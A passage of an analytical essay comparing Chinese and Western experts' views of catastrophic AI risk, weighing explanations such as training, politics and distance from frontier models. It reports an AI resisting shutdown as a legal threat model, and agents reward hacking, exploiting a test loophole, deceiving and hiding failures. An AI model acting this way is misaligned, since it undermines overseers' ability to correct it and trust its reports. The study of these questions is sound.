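According to this argument, the danger begins only if people stop valuing AI. But the second step covers only one motive, fear of people. An AI system that wanted the world's electricity for its own purposes could harm people without fearing them. People can also value AI in general and still threaten a particular system, just as a farmer who depends on tractors scraps old ones. Gans says it is vital to take the risk seriously, but expects malicious people to do harm with AI before any superintelligence does.

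At the same conference, Judy Chevalier questioned Jones's figure for the value of a life. She suggested about $750,000 instead of $10 million, based on what society spends to guard against asteroids. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $7,500 to each American, or about a month's income, instead of $100,000.

Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, assume that the danger is real. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), they argue that people will want to switch off an AI system with the wrong goals. This gives the system a reason to stop them, which gives people even more reason to act quickly.

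Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 point if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 points, and the opponent gets none. Each side then scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

Salib and Goldstein would change these incentives by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring basic lawsuits. For instance, people might offer a system computing power in return for a cancer cure. If future trade is worth another 5 points to each side, each gets 8 points from lasting peace but still only 4 from launching a surprise attack. However, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade helps only if each side trusts the other to keep trading.

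The plan also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could, even if AI becomes better than people at everything, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist to free up time for surgery. They accept that the plan fails if people no longer have a meaningful comparative advantage, which could happen in Cai's second phase, when machines tend to replace all human jobs.

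Other Western lawyers propose more conventional measures. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Noam Kolt wants lawmakers to prepare for rare disasters that affect a whole society. Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that regulating particular uses of AI is not enough.

The table puts the four groups together. It shows what prominent members write about, since nobody has surveyed all four with the same questions.

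| | AI scientists and safety researchers | Economists and lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| China | Zeng, Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo warn that people could lose control of AI | Cai and Jiang Xiaojuan write about jobs; Sun Xiaoxia and Zhi Zhenfeng about proportionate rules and liability |
| West | Pachocki, Cotra and Hubinger warn of catastrophe | Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write about jobs; Jones, Salib and Kolt about catastrophe |

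### Professional training

If training explains the differences, people with the same training should reason alike whichever country they work in, and to a large extent they do. Cai's proposals are much closer to Acemoglu's than to Zhou Bowen's, and Zeng has more in common with Hubinger than with Cai.

Each profession also has its own idea of good evidence. A labour economist can test a theory about wages with millions of job advertisements, but has no data on human extinction. A lawyer usually needs someone who has suffered a loss and someone who can pay for it. Young scholars in either field will find it easier to build a career studying unemployment or copyright than studying a disaster that has never happened, even if they think the disaster is more important.

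But professional training doesn't determine how people judge AI risk. Jones used an ordinary method from road safety to put a price on extinction, and Salib used contract law to think about a war with machines. Few AI researchers in the University College London survey named extinction as their main worry, so a computer science degree doesn't reliably make people alarmed about it either.

Profession also doesn't explain part of the right-hand column. Jones, Chevalier, Gans and Danial Lashkari have argued with one another about how much to spend on preventing extinction and whether the danger makes sense. In China, the ShanghaiTech note describes Jones's models, but no similar debate among Chinese economists is known. Some of it may be in journals that are hard to search. If Chinese economists really aren't having this debate, their training doesn't explain why, because they learn much the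 same methods as American economists.

### What Chinese scholars can publish

Politics is an obvious possible explanation for the differences. If political pressure keeps Chinese scholars from saying what they think, their writing should follow the official line and change when that line changes, and they should say different things in private.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an article for an American national-security think tank, Lee (2026) argues that Americans mostly debate safety against speed, while the main debate in China is control against speed. In September 2026, for example, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and more home-grown technology,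 but not a slowdown.

Companies face similar pressures. Lee thinks Chinese developers usually worry more about a model producing politically forbidden content than about one crossing a danger threshold in the future, because forbidden content could ruin the business now. Scholars who advise these companies, or the ministries that regulate them, have good reason to work on the immediate problem.

A little evidence suggests that people speak more freely in private. For *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, Lin (2026) talked to Chinese engineers and safety specialists after the American warnings of September 2026. One software entrepreneur would discuss the subject only anonymously because it was sensitive.

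Even so, Chinese writers are free to mention extinction. Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, said in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom, but Zeng had talked about it in Beijing two months earlier. That same month, a leading developer at DeepSeek wrote on WeChat that humanity had never hesitated to destroy itself. He wrote that he had no choice but to join a cruel arms race, because other companies' models would keep improving even if he quit or sabotaged his own models. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that the post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, largely because it also compared Anthropic's possible control of advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The developer later stressed that these were personal opinions.

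In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower development.

Recommending a slowdown or a halt therefore seems more sensitive than discussing the risk. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese economist could probably publish an estimate of the chance of extinction, but would find it harder to conclude that China should stop. Scholars who hope to be useful to a ministry have little reason to study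 a danger that has no acceptable remedy.

### Reading silence and agreement

Logogram sensibly argues that Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party policy and may sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have considerable freedom when leaders haven't settled on a view. Their statements in those cases are some indication of what they think.

Chinese economists' silence about a risk is much weaker evidence of their views than what they write. Suppose that 30 out of 100 Chinese economists privately worry about extinction, but only three of those 30 ever write about it. Then 97 will be silent, 27 of them worried. Learning that one of these economists has never written about extinction should therefore lower the chance that the economist is worried only from 30% to about 28%. Silence would be more informative if worried economists could publish easily and usually did.

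Agreement with the leadership can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose Xi Jinping calls for AI to stay under human control, and 27 of the 30 worried economists repeat the phrase. Suppose 42 of the 70 who aren't worried also repeat it, because it is safe to say and may help them get a grant. Then only 27 of the 69 economists who repeat it, or 39%, are worried.

These numbers are invented, but the same caution applies to institutions. The government's support for the safety association shows that officials find it useful, and the Qiushi article may express only the journal's own view. Still, its publication means scholars have permission to write about human survival. If politics has kept economists quiet, we should expect more of them to do so in 2027. Some may write because the subject now helps their careers, so even many such articles wouldn't prove that they had been worried all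 along.

### Knowledge of alignment research

Chinese economists and lawyers may also say little about loss of control because they don't know the arguments. If so, we would expect those who study alignment research to become more worried than similar colleagues who don't, and we would expect scholars who dismiss the danger to often be answering weak versions of the arguments.

Chinese scientists know a good deal about this research. According to Logogram, many of them, especially younger ones, follow the international debate closely, but some senior figures' ideas read as if they had never faced tough criticism. For example, a 2021 paper that Huang Tiejun co-wrote uses "consciousness" both for a way of learning quickly and for a quality that lets AI evade human control. Huang and his co-authors also recommend evolutionary algorithms for giving machines human values, but say a paragraph later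 that this would be extremely difficult.

A reader who commented on Logogram's post searched a map of scientific papers and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese institutions contributed more than 10%, though this is a rough count. Most of the clusters were about technical faults, such as models making mistakes when an image is slightly altered. Chinese companies' interest in safety seems to be growing. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside safety evaluation of one of its models. Concordia AI designed the tests itself, and DeepSeek could not change the findings.

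The legal scholars' work gives some support to this explanation. Liu Yanhong argued against laws that would bind the machines, but most safety researchers want laws that bind the companies building them. Sun Xiaoxia's theory of risk doesn't treat an AI system's goals as a separate danger. An author who knew the alignment literature well would probably have addressed both points.

Gans listened to people who feared extinction but still answered only the case in which AI acts in self-defence, so this gap isn't peculiar to China. Ignorance of the argument is also becoming a less convincing explanation, since Chinese economists have been able to read Bostrom's paperclip example on Qiushi's website since July 2026. Field found that a short explanation of the danger hardly changed AI experts' minds, which suggests that many people would stay sceptical even after learning the argument.

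### Distance from the most capable models

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, has another explanation. On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's proposal, a journalist asked him about the American calls for a slowdown. He answered that American companies have so much computing power that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese developers might therefore have to "speed up their pace" until they could sense those dangers too (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*).

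Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, agrees that people in American labs may see more dangerous things, because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. Many people in the Chinese industry think so too. The engineers and safety specialists who spoke to Lin knew about existential risk but regarded loss of control as an American problem for now, and were much more concerned with catching up.

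If distance is the reason, Chinese developers should become alarmed once their own models behave like the American ones. Their models have already begun to. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reports on a paper, co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which says that agents are learning to exploit loopholes in training instead of solving problems as intended. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) adds that the DeepSeek paper calls agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy". It also reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, exploited a loophole in its closed test environment during a cybersecurity test.

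*China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (The Star, 2026) reports that agents built on Chinese models have learned to deceive, get around restrictions and hide their failures.

Chinese developers can therefore already observe some of the behaviour that worries American researchers, contrary to what Xu suggested. But Liang's paper warns about training and doesn't predict catastrophe. An engineer can see an agent cheat and conclude that the scoring needs improvement, while a colleague sees the same thing and fears for humanity. People also don't need an advanced model to worry, since Bostrom and Huang Tiejun were writing about superintelligence years before ChatGPT. Distance may affect how urgent the danger feels, but it can't fully explain the differences.

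Xu's advice is also odd if the American warnings are right, because Chinese developers would reach the danger sooner, with less time to prepare. The advice makes more sense if they distrust American reports and want evidence from their own models. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Lin that Amodei's proposal looks hypocritical from China, because he also supports the export controls that already hold Chinese companies back. Huawei would also benefit from faster development because it makes AI chips. But Xu added that developers must balance progress against risk, and should at least ensure that AI does good rather than evil, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026).

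Distance could matter inside the West as well. Gans noticed that the people who feared extinction tended to come from Silicon Valley. They may know more about the latest models, or people who expect AI to become extremely powerful may be more likely to move there.

The next year or two should provide a better test of Xu's explanation. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If their models catch up and their leaders still see no special danger, Xu's explanation will look much weaker.

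### Chinese culture

Some commentators explain the differences by culture. An AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts a Chinese cultural view of AI as part of nature with apocalyptic Western views. In *On Social Reality in China* (2026), alkjash emphasises shame, cynicism about human nature and a nationalism that grew out of past humiliation. Its author left China at the age of four and labels the argument "intuitions and anecdotes".

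Neither source tests its claim. Zeng Yi and Cai Fang grew up in the same culture and stress very different dangers, so Chinese culture in general can't explain the difference. Official attitudes can also change faster than a culture does. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers came to believe sincerely in the dangers of climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s.

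Some differences that look cultural may come from recent history. In *Boarding China's Last Bus*, Qian (2026) traces the public's apparent enthusiasm for AI to the mass layoffs of the 1990s, which taught people that they had to keep up with unavoidable change or be left behind. People who rush to learn AI tools for this reason may seem optimistic in polls while fearing for their jobs.

A fairer test of culture's influence would compare economists in China with Chinese-speaking economists in Taiwan and Singapore, who share some of the same traditions but don't answer to the Communist Party.
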